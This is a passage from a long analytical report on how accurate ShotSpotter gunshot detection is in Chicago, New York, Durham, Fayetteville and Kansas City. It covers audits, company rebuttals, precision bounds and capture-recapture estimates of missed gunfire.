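The office also tried to find out how often alerts led police to stop people. It matched 1,056 alerts, or 2.1 percent, to at least one report of an investigatory stop. Officers stopped 1,740 people in these incidents, and as many as seven after a single alert. They patted somebody down after 825 of these alerts and made an arrest after 244. They recovered a gun after 152, or about one in seven of the alerts with a recorded stop and 0.3 percent of all alerts.

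The true number of stops is probably higher. Officers are supposed to write a ten-digit event number on each report, but in about four-fifths of the matched cases they wrote only the last five digits, and the office had to reconstruct the first five. The office also found another 1,366 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match any alert. Staff read 72 of these and found 13 in which the officer had been responding to a specific alert but had filed the stop under a different number.

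Ten of the 72 stops were more troubling because the officers were not responding to an alert. They cited how often alerts occurred in the area as part of their reason for stopping someone or for how they handled the stop. One stop began with a car parked more than a foot from the curb. In another, a man with a heavy object in his sweatshirt pocket had made a rude gesture at the officers, who wrote that the many alerts nearby led them to believe the object might be a gun. Officers patted both people down and found no weapon. The office could identify an arrest in only one of the ten stops.

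This sample is too small to show how common the practice was, but the practice means that a false alert can do harm after police have left the scene. Every alert adds to a street's reputation, including the tens of thousands for which police found no evidence of a gun crime, so an officer who relies on that reputation is relying on a count of unverified sounds.

### New York's looser rule

The New York City Comptroller's audit, published in June 2024, used numbers from the NYPD's tracking report. The NYPD accepts a 911 call, a recovered firearm or an arrest at the scene as confirmation of an alert. This standard is looser than Chicago's, which required officers to find enough evidence to record a crime.

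The auditors first examined July 2022, which had the fiscal year's lowest score under the contract formula, and September 2022, the most recent month then available. Police had confirmed 20 percent of alerts in July and 17 percent in September. Because these rates were low, the auditors added the first six months of 2023, when the rate was between 8 and 13 percent. They did not choose the months at random, and they cautioned against projecting the results onto other periods.

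July 2022 therefore had the worst contract score of its fiscal year and the highest confirmation rate of the eight months. In the first half of 2023, every borough passed the contract's 90 percent target, but the confirmation rate was well below the previous summer's. We would expect this pattern if the system had started to send more alerts of lower quality, since extra alerts raise the contract score and lower the confirmed share. The pattern does not prove this, because the auditors had data from two months of one summer and six months of the following winter and spring, and the amount of gunfire that leaves evidence may change with the season.

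For June 2023 the auditors broke the alerts down by disposition and estimated the time that officers spent on those they did not confirm:

| Disposition, June 2023 | Alerts | Share | Average time per alert | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 122 | 13% | not included | not included |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% | 32 minutes | 411.2 |
| Unfounded | 47 | 5% | 20 minutes | 15.7 |

The 13 percent may depend on the rule about 911 calls. Somebody had called 911 about 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings, and police confirmed the other 33 without a call. The auditors do not say how many of the 89 also had casings, a victim or other evidence. If a call alone were not enough to confirm a shooting, the number of confirmed alerts would be between 33 and 122, or 3.5 to 13 percent. New York's rates are similar to Chicago's partly by coincidence, because the two cities count different things.

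The time spent on unconfirmed and unfounded alerts comes to 426.9 hours, or about 36 twelve-hour shifts if one officer answered each alert and twice that if two did. The data don't support precision to a tenth of an hour. The auditors measured the time from the officers' arrival until the dispatcher learned the outcome, which the police pointed out can happen while officers are still searching or after they have moved on. The averages are also two to three times as long as a typical visit in Durham.

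The auditors called these hours a potential waste. That's fair when a firework set off the alert, but looking for victims and evidence after real gunfire is ordinary police work, even if the officers find nothing. The NYPD said that on-duty patrol officers answer the alerts, so responding requires no overtime. The auditors replied that time spent on unnecessary investigations could still increase the need for overtime elsewhere.

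### The police and the company object

The NYPD rejected the confirmation rate as a measure of the system, arguing mainly that the tracking report records only what officers found in their first investigation. Detectives might confirm a shooting weeks later, but the department does not track whether they do. The New York City Comptroller answered that nobody could test this claim without data that the department had chosen not to collect.

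Later confirmations would raise the confirmed share substantially only if they were very common. For June 2023, detectives would have had to confirm 348 of the 771 unconfirmed alerts to bring the share to half. Confirming all 771 would have brought it to 95 percent rather than 100, because officers had already classed 47 alerts as unfounded.

The department may also have had more information than its argument suggests. In a passage that SoundThinking (2024) quotes with approval, the police complained that the auditors had failed to mention that the "overwhelming majority" of alerts lead to a complaint report and then to an investigation by precinct detectives. If so, someone could have used the case files for a single month to count how many of the 771 alerts detectives later confirmed. The passage also gives a reason not to compare paperwork between cities. By this account most alerts in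 New York lead to a report, whereas about 86 percent of responses in Chicago led to no criminal case report, and that difference is better evidence about the two departments' procedures than about gunfire.

The police had a stronger point about what should replace the contract formula. The auditors recommended "more meaningful performance standards", and the department said it was open to suggestions but had never received any. The auditors replied that the police should find a way to include confirmations that come in later, but they did not propose a formula. There is no obvious formula, since a contract that paid only for confirmed alerts would penalize the company for detecting real gunfire that the police could not confirm, for example because the gunman picked up the casings.

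The auditors also wanted the NYPD to publish the number of alerts, the percentage confirmed, the number of misses and the time officers spent responding. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, but it worried that people unfamiliar with the data could misinterpret them. That concern is reasonable, since people have misinterpreted Chicago's 9 percent. But the public is no better informed if the department withholds the confirmation rate while the company advertises 97 percent.

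The company's chief executive, Ralph Clark, replied in a July 2024 letter that the audit "measures the wrong thing" and ignores whether the system tells police about gunfire in real time, helps them respond quickly and saves lives. Those are reasonable ways to judge a gunshot detector's usefulness, but a city also needs to know the detector's error rate.

Clark also gave reasons why real gunfire might go unconfirmed. Revolvers don't eject their casings, and casings from a shot fired inside a car may stay there. Shooters collect casings because police can trace them through a national database. Witnesses refuse to talk, and at night officers often can't get access to private cameras. These reasons are plausible, and they show why nobody should count the 771 unconfirmed alerts as errors. The letter accuses the auditors of doing that. The charge is mostly unfair, because their table separates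 unconfirmed alerts from unfounded ones, but the auditors gave some grounds for it by describing the confirmed share as a measure of how well the system detects shootings.

SoundThinking contradicts itself about the definition. In its letter, it says that the auditors used their own metric and disregarded the department's, but a few pages later it criticizes "the standard that NYPD uses to confirm a ShotSpotter alert". The later passage is accurate, since the auditors got their categories from police records.

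Clark attached recordings of New York alerts that the police had not confirmed, and wrote that even an untrained listener could tell they were gunfire. If he is right, some unconfirmed alerts were real. But the company selected the recordings, so they cannot show how many of the 771 were real. A random selection from the same month, played to listeners who did not work for the company, would have been much more persuasive.

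### What the cities did next

Chicago and New York had similar confirmation rates but made opposite decisions. The New York City Comptroller recommended that the NYPD not renew its contract, due to expire in December 2024, without a more thorough evaluation. The NYPD refused, saying that losing the system could endanger the public and that there was no time for an evaluation before the renewal, although the auditors noted that almost six months remained. The NYPD kept the system, and its 2026 policy describes how officers use it.

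Chicago had extended its contract in December 2020, eight months before the Inspector General's report, and kept using the system for three years after the report. Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had campaigned on ending the contract, shut the system off in September 2024. *Chicago voters to weigh in on restoring gunshot-detection technology* (Hecke, 2026) reports that Johnson said the city had spent $100 million on "walkie-talkies on a stick". The same article describes a murder in August 2024 that police went to only because of an alert, as nobody had called to report the gunfire. Supporters of the system think cases like this justify many wasted trips, and a confirmation rate isn't enough to determine whether they are right.

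The city then asked nine companies, including ShotSpotter, to propose a citywide network. Officials had reviewed the proposals by November 2025, but no replacement followed. On October 20, 2026, the chief procurement officer, Sharla Roberts, announced a pilot program by letter, shortly before a council committee met to ask why there was no replacement. *Facing City Council grilling, Johnson administration suddenly announces gunshot detection 'pilot'* (Hecke, 2026) reports that no one from the administration came to the hearing and that one alderman complained that the mayor's office had not consulted the police.

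In a nonbinding vote two weeks later, nearly 72 percent of Chicago voters supported a return to gunshot detection, by the unofficial count. The ballot question said the technology "informs first responders when gunshots are detected", which assumes that the detected sounds are gunshots. The audits could not establish that.

A poll from that September gives a better idea of what residents think. WTTW News' *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System* (2026) reports that 69 percent of 1,108 adults thought a system would help officers respond faster, and 59 percent thought it would send officers to places where there had been no gunfire, so at least 28 percent thought both. Many Chicagoans apparently expect false alerts but don't consider them a decisive objection, which makes it more useful to know how many there would be.

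The pilot was supposed to begin by November 3 in six police districts on the South and West Sides, using one company's equipment. On November 10, after protests from council members, Roberts said the city had halted the plan and would test products from several companies instead, WTTW News reports. She gave no firm starting date. The city could learn more from testing several systems than from testing one, especially if they cover the same streets. But if Chicago judges them by the old disposition codes, most of the results will again be coded 19-P.

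On November 18, without waiting for the new plan, the council gave Roberts 30 days to award a contract for a replacement or explain the delay, according to Lum (2026), in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*. The deadline is therefore about December 18, 2026.

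## What does an unconfirmed alert show?

Whichever system Chicago buys, its officers will answer many alerts and find no evidence of gunfire. SoundThinking says such alerts are usually real gunfire that left no trace, while its critics tend to count them as mistakes. Police records alone can't show which side is right, but they do limit what each can claim.

### Two explanations for an empty street

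SoundThinking gives several reasons why officers may find nothing after real gunfire, in addition to the revolvers, collected casings and silent witnesses that its chief executive, Ralph Clark, mentioned in his reply to the New York audit. Many alerts come late at night, when officers can't see much and can't reasonably wake a whole block to look for witnesses. A device called a brass catcher keeps a gun's casings from falling to the ground, and casings that do fall are small and may roll under a parked car or into a storm drain. The company also says that the accuracy of a disposition depends on the information officers enter, and that some departments require much more thorough investigations than others.

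In *Four Fact-Based Arguments Refuting Bogus and Dishonest Claims About ShotSpotter*, Clark also compares alerts with 911 calls. He writes that most calls about gunfire don't lead to physical evidence either, and asks, "Do we get rid of 911 systems too?" He argues more generally that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

Critics think the company selling a gunshot detector should have to show that its alerts are right. The company decides which sounds become alerts, keeps the recordings and collects the fee, while the city supplies the patrol cars and residents live with the police visits. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* says the contract gives the company a significant incentive to over-report and no penalty for false alerts. According to Urgent Communications' *New York joins cities questioning ShotSpotter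 costs, benefits*, Brad Lander, then the comptroller, wanted a new contract to reduce the fee if, say, more than half of alerts were not linked to a confirmed shooting.

That is a reasonable argument about who should pay for the evidence, but it doesn't show how many alerts were right. Some news coverage has counted every alert that police did not confirm as an error. CBS News, for example, reported that the New York system produced "false alarms 87% of the time".

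### Upper and lower bounds on precision

The New York City Comptroller's count for June 2023 was 122 confirmed alerts, 771 unconfirmed and 47 unfounded, out of 940. Suppose that the police labels are right, so that every confirmed alert was gunfire and no unfounded one was. Precision is lowest if all 771 unconfirmed alerts were false, and highest if all of them were real:

- lowest possible precision = 122 ÷ 940 = 13 percent
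- highest possible precision = (122 + 771) ÷ 940 = 95 percent

The records are consistent with any figure between these two, which are 82 percentage points apart because police left 82 percent of the alerts unconfirmed. A larger sample would not narrow the gap. Ten years of similar records would give a very precise figure for the unconfirmed share but no more information about what set off those alerts.

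CBS News treated the lower bound on precision as a measurement. The company errs in the other direction: its figure of 0.36 percent for false alerts implies a precision of more than 99 percent, which is above the upper bound, though that figure covers all its clients and earlier years.

Both bounds change if the police labels are wrong. Police may confirm a false alert because of an old casing or a mistaken 911 caller. They may also class an alert as unfounded when they find teenagers with firecrackers, even though someone had fired a gun too.

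### How often does real gunfire leave evidence?

One more number would be enough to pick a point between the bounds. Let *p* be precision, and let *s* be the chance that police find evidence when an alert is real gunfire. If police never confirm a false alert, an alert ends up confirmed only when it is real and the evidence turns up. The confirmed share, *c*, is therefore

*c* = *p* × *s*, which means that *p* = *c* ÷ *s*.

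With New York's 13 percent for *c*, three guesses at *s* give very different detectors:

| Share of real gunfire that police confirm (*s*) | Real gunfire among 940 alerts | Precision (*p*) | Real gunfire among the 818 alerts not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 813 | 87% | 85% |
| 25% | 488 | 52% | 45% |
| 50% | 244 | 26% | 15% |

The confirmation rate fits every row equally well, so the dispute between the company and its critics is largely about *s*, although neither side usually gives a value for it.

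Clark's principle is partly right, as the last column shows. A fruitless search multiplies the odds that an alert was real by 1 − *s*. If police find evidence of only 15 percent of real gunfire, the odds fall by only 15 percent. If they find evidence of half of it, the odds halve. Finding nothing is therefore evidence against the alert, but it is weak evidence when searches rarely succeed. The company's defense relies on a low *s*, which also means that officers usually find nothing even when the detector is right.

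The formula needs a correction if police confirm some false alerts. If *e* is the share of false alerts that they confirm, then *c* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*e*, and *p* = (*c* − *e*) ÷ (*s* − *e*). With *s* at 25 percent, an *e* of only 5 percent lowers the estimate of New York's precision from 52 to 40 percent. The correction matters in New York because a 911 call is enough to confirm an alert there.

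Those 911 calls can also be used to roughly check the company's position. New York police estimate that people report 20 to 25 percent of gunfire to 911, a figure the company has quoted in its defense. In June 2023, 89 of the 940 alerts had both a call and a confirmation. If those 89 were a fifth of the real gunfire, 445 alerts were real and precision was 47 percent. If they were a quarter, precision was 38 percent. Clark puts the reported share at 10 to 20 percent, and at 10 percent nearly all the alerts could have been real.

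This check assumes that police followed their own rule and confirmed every alert that had a call. If they left some of those alerts unconfirmed, precision was higher. The estimates of unreported gunfire are also unreliable, since anyone who makes them by counting alerts without a call has assumed that those alerts are gunfire. Still, a 20 percent reporting rate is hard to reconcile with 97 percent accuracy in New York, and the company has relied on both figures.

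### What police found in Durham and Fayetteville

Duke University's Wilson Center for Science and Justice has sponsored evaluations in two North Carolina cities, and both compare alerts that had a matching 911 call with alerts that did not. The first, by Cook and Soliman, covers Durham. The second, *Evaluation of Fayetteville’s ShotSpotter Installation* (Gettleman and Kendall, August 2025), covers the system's first 18 months in three zones of about one square mile each.

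Fayetteville's records of alerts are unusually detailed. Under department policy, officers should search thoroughly, look for witnesses and cameras, and log the outcome even if they find nothing. The results go into a workbook that held 975 alert records, some for the same incident. The workbook has no field for "confirmed", so Gettleman and Kendall counted an alert as confirmed if any of 21 other fields held relevant information, such as casings, property damage, a witness, an arrest or just a case number. By that generous rule, they counted 320 alerts, or 33 percent, as confirmed.

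| How police learned of it | Confirmed, Durham | Confirmed, Fayetteville | Casings found, Fayetteville |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert and 911 call | 44.9% (96 of 214) | 67.2% (137 of 204) | 52.5% |
| Alert only | 8.8% (73 of 825) | 23.7% (183 of 771) | 16.5% |
| 911 call only | 27.7% (113 of 408) | not available | not available |

Fayetteville's definition of "confirmed" was looser than Durham's, and its officers may have searched harder, so its higher rates don't show that the system was more accurate there.

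Among Fayetteville's alerts without a 911 call, officers found casings after 22.6 percent of those for multiple gunshots, 11.3 percent of those for a single gunshot and 7.5 percent of those the company had marked only as "probable gunfire". The last figure comes from eight finds in 106 alerts, so its difference from the single-shot figure could be chance. In Durham, Cook and Soliman found that each additional shot raised the chance of confirmation by 3.4 percentage points and of a 911 call by 5.9 points.

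Gettleman and Kendall declined to estimate the system's accuracy. With their data, they could not distinguish false alerts from real gunfire that left no witness or physical evidence. They also had no information on what officers found after 911 calls without an alert, so they could not compare the system's accuracy with that of residents. The matching of calls to alerts was also uncertain, since the workbook lists 204 alerts with a call, but the city's dispatch data for the same zones and period list only 106.

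The company SoundThinking, in its *Evaluation of Duke Law Study on Fayetteville’s ShotSpotter Installation*, examines 964 alerts from the city's public dashboard and presents the 752 that had no 911 call as occurrences of gunfire that police would not have known about. It later accepts that the data cannot establish whether the unconfirmed alerts were real. It also objects, fairly, that the study used proxies for confirmation, but the proxy for alerts was so loose that it probably made the system look better.

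### False alarms, or real shots that left less behind?

In Durham, police were five times as likely to confirm an alert if somebody had also called 911, and in Fayetteville they were nearly three times as likely. This may be because alerts without a call include many more fireworks and backfiring cars, or because they are real shots of a kind that leaves less evidence, such as a single round fired into the air with nobody nearby.

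If real shots were equally likely to leave evidence with or without a call, the formula gives a precision of at most 20 percent for Durham's alert-only group (8.8 ÷ 44.9). If unreported shots were half as likely to leave evidence as reported ones, the limit would be 39 percent. If they were a fifth as likely, every alert could have been real. For Fayetteville, the limit is 35 percent if both kinds of shots were equally likely to leave evidence and 71 percent if unreported shots were half as likely.

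The company's standard reasons for missing casings don't explain this gap by themselves. Revolvers, dark streets and storm drains are presumably about as common whether or not somebody calls 911, yet Fayetteville's officers found casings after half of the alerts that came with a call. To explain why they found so few after the other alerts, the company has to argue that unreported gunfire differs from reported gunfire in ways that make casings less likely to be found.

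The number of shots probably explains some of the difference in Fayetteville between alerts with a call and alerts without one, because people are more likely to call about a long burst than a single shot, and a long burst drops more casings. But it seems to explain only a small part. About three-quarters of the alerts with a call were for multiple gunshots, compared with 44 percent of the others. If officers had found casings after alerts with a call at the same rates as after alert-only cases of the same type, they would have found them 19 percent of the time. They found them 52.5 percent of the time. The calculation is crude because "multiple" covers both two shots and twenty, and a finer breakdown would explain somewhat more of the difference.

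In Fayetteville, officers found property damage after 22.1 percent of alerts with a call and only 1.4 percent of those without one. People whose property has just been hit tend to call the police, and they can show officers where to look. That favors the company's explanation, since an alert can be correct even if the shot hit nothing. Officers also spent about 19 minutes at scenes with both an alert and a call, and about 11 minutes at scenes with an alert alone. The extra time may have helped them find more evidence, or finding evidence may have kept them there.

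In Durham, a 911 call seems to have made it easier for police to confirm a shooting without physical evidence. Cook and Soliman report that police collected evidence in 71 of the 73 confirmed shootings known only from an alert, but in 74 of the 209 that somebody had reported to 911. Police must have confirmed most of the reported shootings in some other way, perhaps from what the caller or another witness told them. The confirmation rate was 8.8 percent for alerts without a call and 33.6 percent for all incidents with one. Counting only cases with collected evidence, the rates were much closer, at 8.6 percent and 11.9 percent. Part of the difference in confirmation rates therefore reflects how police can confirm a shooting rather than whether a gun was fired.

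Fayetteville's incident numbers give some support to Clark's comparison with 911. An incident number means a call or alert was serious enough for a police report. Gettleman and Kendall found one for 17.8 percent of alerts without a call and 18.0 percent of 911 calls without an alert. Only 1.5 percent of the alerts had a number that also appeared in the city's public file of crimes against persons, compared with 5.8 percent of the calls. But that file covers crimes with a human victim, and people are especially likely to call about those. It would omit a shot fired into the air, even if people saw it happen.

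Another of their tests is weaker evidence against the system than it seems. The monthly number of 911 calls about gunfire rose and fell with the number of recorded gunshot crimes, with a correlation of 0.55. Adding the alerts to the calls reduced the correlation to 0.26, which was no longer statistically significant. Gettleman and Kendall took this to mean that the extra alerts did not correspond to more actual gunshots. However, the comparison begins in March 2022, and the alerts did not start until September 2023. They then added about 40 reports a month to the total while recorded gun crime was falling, which would have weakened the correlation even if every alert had been right.

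Neither explanation accounts for everything. Some alerts that nobody else reported were certainly real, because police found physical evidence after 71 of them in Durham alone. But if all of Durham's alerts were real, gunfire without a 911 call was at most a fifth as likely to leave proof as gunfire with one. In Fayetteville, the number of shots falls far short of explaining a difference that large, and nobody has shown that property damage and helpful callers explain the rest. It is more plausible that a substantial share of alerts were false, but the data are too weak to show whether that share is a fifth or two-thirds.

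### The comparison in Kansas City

Researchers can limit the effect of differences between police departments by comparing neighborhoods within a single city. Eric Piza and his colleagues did this in Kansas City, Missouri, where ShotSpotter has covered about 3.5 square miles since 2012. They used more than 80,000 reports of shots fired from 2007 to 2019, leaving out the days around July 4 and New Year's Eve. They weighted the reports from other places and from before the system started so that this comparison group resembled the covered area in crime, time of day, weather, poverty and other respects.

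Police classed just over 33 percent of reports in the covered area as unfounded, compared with about 30 percent of other reports before weighting. Piza (2024), in *I studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City*, describes the result as "15% more likely". The 15 percent is an increase in odds, so the increase in probability is smaller, from 30 percent to about 33 percent.

Kansas City also used "unfounded" more broadly than New York. The code covered any report for which no evidence of gunfire surfaced, including cases that New York would call unconfirmed. If officers had used it for every such report, they would have found evidence for two-thirds of all reports, about twice the rate for 911 calls in Durham. More likely, they did not always use the code when they found nothing.

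The study also compares alerts with calls only indirectly, because the company's alert records had no case numbers. The researchers could not tell which reports had started as alerts, so they treated every report from the covered area as exposed to the system. They expected a large overlap, since there were 11,517 alerts and 12,422 reports. Any reports in that group that came from ordinary 911 calls would tend to hide a difference between alerts and calls.

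Piza writes that the data could not explain the higher unfounded rate. He mentions revolvers and victims who don't cooperate, and calls false alerts "one viable explanation". He also reports that police collected substantially more ballistic evidence in the covered area than in comparable places. A detector could increase both the amount of evidence and the unfounded rate if it told police about some unreported shootings but also sent them to many more places where they found nothing.

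### How a city could measure *s*

To measure *s*, a city needs cases of gunfire that it knows about from a source other than the alert or the officers' search, such as security footage of a muzzle flash, an officer who saw the shooting, or a hospital record of a gunshot wound. The city could then estimate *s* as the share of these cases, among those that also produced an alert, in which the responding officers' search found evidence. If the footage or hospital record itself counted as evidence found, the estimate would be 100 percent.

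In 2023, Durham police collected physical evidence in 68 percent of shootings with a wounded or dead victim in the area with sensors and 90 percent in the rest of the city, according to Cook and Soliman. Police search for less time after other gunfire, which probably leaves less evidence, so 68 percent is best treated as an upper limit on how often they find evidence of real gunfire in the sensor area. Adjusting for this limit raises the lowest plausible precision of alerts without a 911 call from about 9 percent to 13 percent.

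A city could also send a second team in daylight to a random sample of unconfirmed alerts, with metal detectors and time to ask for camera footage. Suppose New York had done this in June 2023 and found fresh evidence at 10 percent of the sites. That would imply about 77 more real shootings among the 771 unconfirmed alerts, and the lower bound on precision would rise from 13 to 21 percent without assuming a value for *s*. It would also suggest that the first search had found only about 60 percent of the available evidence. A second search can't find casings that somebody has taken away or that stayed in a revolver. Police could estimate how common revolvers are from the guns they seize, though people caught with a gun may carry different kinds from people who aren't caught.

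The known shootings also have to resemble the alerts. A city would need separate values of *s* for single shots and long bursts, for day and night, and for shootings with and without a 911 call. About half of Durham's alerts were for a single shot, as were about half of Fayetteville's alerts without a 911 call. An *s* estimated mainly from shootings with victims would be too high for single-shot alerts, and dividing by it would make the detector look less accurate than it is.

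## How can missed gunfire be counted?

Police can search again after an unconfirmed alert, but they learn of a missed gunshot only if a caller, a patrol officer or a victim reports it. The other misses never enter the records, so the detector's recall looks better than it is.

In Durham, Cook and Soliman found that the gunshot detection system sent alerts for 169 of 282 confirmed shootings, or 60 percent. The 282 leave out shootings that produced neither an alert nor a call, all of which the system missed. They also include 73 shootings that police know about only because of an alert, which count as detections by definition. Residents called in the other 209, and the system sent alerts for 96 of those, or 46 percent. This is a fairer test because the callers noticed the shootings without the system's help.

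### Two lists and their overlap

Zoologists use the same reasoning to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If a quarter of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. The method is called capture-recapture, and researchers have applied it to people since 1949, according to *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey*.

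For gunfire, the two catches are the list of shootings known from alerts and the list known from 911 calls. If the lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ shootings and have *m* in common, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

Suppose police in a town know of 500 shootings from alerts and 400 from calls, with 250 on both lists. The estimated total number of shootings is then *N* = 500 × 400 ÷ 250 = 800.

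| | Phoned in | Not phoned in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| No alert | 150 | 150 (estimated) | 300 |
| Total | 400 | 400 | 800 |

The detector caught 250 of the 400 shootings that residents phoned in, a recall of 62.5 percent. If it did equally well on the rest, the 500 shootings it caught in total imply that there were 800 shootings. The police know of only 650 from the calls and the detector combined, and using that number as the total would put recall at 77 percent.

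If the first list also includes 200 false alerts that nobody phones in and that the police mistake for gunfire, it grows to 700, and *N* rises to 700 × 400 ÷ 250 = 1,120. Callers then seem to report 36 percent of gunfire (250 of 700) instead of 50 percent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease-counting studies, gives the general rule that false entries in one list multiply the estimated total by 1 divided by that list's precision. Here precision is 500/700, so the estimate is multiplied by 1.4, from 800 to 1,120.

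The detector's estimated recall is *n*₁ ÷ *N*, which simplifies to *m* ÷ *n*₂. The number of alerts cancels out, so a city can estimate recall without knowing how many alerts were false, as long as it can trust the list of calls.

Missed gunfire usually can't be counted, and estimates of recall based on residents' calls can be too low because some callers mistake fireworks for gunfire. Suppose residents phone in 400 real shootings and the detector catches 250 of them, a recall of 62.5 percent. If residents also phone in 100 fireworks that the detector correctly ignores, the estimate falls to 250/500, or 50 percent. Durham's police records show how much this could matter. Of all 622 incidents that residents phoned in, confirmed or not, 34 percent also had an alert, compared with 46 percent of the confirmed ones. Ignored fireworks count as misses in the first figure. The second mostly avoids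 that problem, but it covers only shootings that police could confirm, which tend to involve more rounds and may be easier to detect. Both figures include some indoor shootings that the system does not claim to cover.

### When loud shots reach both lists

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out the conditions the formula requires. The sources must be independent, the analyst must match their entries correctly, every case must have the same chance of appearing in a source, and the population must not change. For gunfire, the last condition means that both lists must cover the same streets over the same period.

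Matching is difficult because a 911 record usually gives the caller's address, which may be a block or two from where the gun was fired. Failing to match a call to its alert makes *m* too small and *N* too large, while pairing a call with an unrelated alert has the opposite effect. In Fayetteville, the city's two sources disagree about how many alerts had a matching call, and choosing one over the other would change *N* by a factor of nearly two.

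Independence is harder still. Ten rounds fired on a residential street are likely to reach both the microphones and somebody willing to call, while one small-caliber round behind a warehouse may reach neither. Suppose half of the invented town's 800 shootings are loud and half are quiet:

| | Shootings | Alerts | Calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 400 | 360 | 320 | 288 |
| Quiet | 400 | 140 | 80 | 28 |
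| All | 800 | 500 | 400 | 316 |

The lists are as long as before, but they now overlap more because callers mostly report loud shots, which are easy for the detector to catch. The estimate of *N* is therefore 633 instead of 800, and recall appears to be 79 percent when it is really 62.5 percent.

Applying the formula to loud and quiet shots separately gives the correct answer, 400 of each. A real city would struggle to do this, because the number of rounds comes from the detector and is often unknown for shootings that it missed. Durham's data can be split by whether anyone was wounded or killed, but this changes the total only from 368 to 370. The change is small because the detector caught about the same share of phoned-in shootings in both groups (48 percent with a victim and 45 percent without), even though residents were much more likely to call when someone had been hit. A characteristic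 distorts the estimate only if it affects the chance of appearing on both lists, as loudness probably does.

Counts of killings have the same weakness. In *How many police homicides in the US*, the statisticians Ball and Lum discuss a government estimate, made from two databases, of about 7,427 homicides by US police over eight years. Lum and Ball explain in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (2015) that lists of homicides are more likely to include well-known victims and killings in daylight, in cities or in front of witnesses. Using data from five other countries, they estimated that the government had missed about a quarter of the killings, according to the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *That Higher Count Of Police Killings* (2015).

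The lists can also depend on each other in the opposite way. A resident who sees a patrol car arrive may decide not to call, which makes *m* too small and estimated recall too low. Similarly, gunshot reports that came mostly from officers in the field fell by 45 percent in Durham's sensor area, presumably because alerts reached the police first. For residents, this effect is probably weaker than that of loudness, since patrol cars took about five and a half minutes to arrive and many callers would have phoned by then.

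Two lists can't reveal how strongly they depend on each other. That takes at least a third list. What an analyst can do is assume a limit on the dependence and calculate the range of totals that it allows, an approach that *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) develops in detail. One measure of dependence is the odds that somebody phones in a detected shooting divided by the odds for an undetected one. If this ratio is 1, the lists are independent. For Durham's confirmed shootings, it gives:

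| Odds ratio | Estimated shootings | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 325 | 52% |
| 1 | 368 | 46% |
| 2 | 454 | 37% |
| 4 | 626 | 27% |

The last row is plausible because the ratio in the example with loud and quiet shots is 4.4. The totals cover only shootings that police could have confirmed if they had known about them. Even so, Durham's recall was probably below the 60 percent that a simple count suggests, unless alerts reduced residents' calls much more than seems likely.

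### New York's 89 calls

New York appears to have the data needed to estimate missed gunfire from the overlap between alerts and 911 calls. In June 2023, 89 of its 122 confirmed alerts also had a 911 call. That overlap would mean that callers report 73 percent of gunfire, but the police estimate that they report only 20 to 25 percent.

New York's confirmation rule explains most of the difference. Because a call is enough to confirm an alert, the list of calls helps determine which alerts are on the confirmed list. Suppose that 400 of the month's 940 alerts were real and residents phoned in 89 of them, or 22 percent. All 89 would count as confirmed, along with, say, 33 of the other 311 for which officers found evidence. Then 73 percent of the 122 confirmed alerts would have a call, even though residents reported only 22 percent of the gunfire.

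The New York City Comptroller's audit doesn't provide a usable second list either. The auditors found 723 calls about outdoor shots that month, but the calls came from the whole city, while the sensors cover about 90 square miles, less than a third of it. Some callers may have heard fireworks, and several may have reported the same shots. The 12 percent recall from dividing 89 by 723 would be as unreliable as the 73 percent.

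A better estimate would take the confirmed shootings in the sensor area that residents phoned in and count how many also had an alert. To avoid the circular rule, police would have to confirm these shootings from evidence other than the call or the alert. The contract formula instead compares all alerts, with or without a call, to misses that are mostly discovered through calls. In January 2022, Manhattan had 102 alerts and 20 known misses, which gave a contract score of 84 percent. If a tenth of those alerts had a matching call, roughly the citywide share in June 2023, there would be about 10 detected shootings and 20 missed ones, and recall would be about a third. This illustrates the possible effect but doesn't estimate Manhattan's recall, because the one-tenth share is citywide and from a later year.

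### Does only 12 percent of gunfire reach 911?

The company often cites a figure from *The geography, incidence, and underreporting of gun violence*, by the economists Carr and Doleac (2016). They used ShotSpotter alerts as their measure of gunfire to estimate how much gun violence is missing from police records. Their 911 data covered Washington, DC, from January 2011 to June 2013.

Carr and Doleac counted the alerts and the 911 calls reporting gunshots for every hour in each of four police districts. Of the 4,483 hours with at least one alert, 982 also had a call. Some of those calls would have come in anyway, since gunfire and calls are both more common at certain hours. They used a regression to estimate how many extra calls came with each extra alert, adjusting for the district, hour, month, year and number of calls at the same time the day before. The estimate was 0.124 extra calls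 per alert, ranging from 0.093 to 0.18 across the districts. They concluded that 12.4 percent of gunfire incidents lead to a call. Strictly, the estimate is 12.4 calls per 100 alerts, so the share of incidents with any call would be lower if some incidents led to several calls.

This is the callers' side of the two-list calculation, *m* ÷ *n*₁, which false alerts do distort. If half the alerts were false and drew no calls, the real ones would have drawn 0.248 calls each, doubling the reporting rate to about 25 percent. Carr and Doleac mention a company-funded study in which employees of seven police departments guessed, on average, that 67 percent of alerts were real. That would put the rate at 18.5 percent. The correction is smaller if false alerts also draw calls, as those caused by fireworks may well do.

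Carr and Doleac acknowledge that there was "no reliable evidence" on how many alerts were false. They left out the days around July 4 and New Year's Eve, partly because fireworks probably caused many false alerts. Their counts suggest this was the right choice, because the excluded days had 48 percent of all alerts but only about 10 percent of the calls reporting gunshots. Celebratory gunfire may explain part of the gap. Removing those days also doesn't establish that the other alerts were real.

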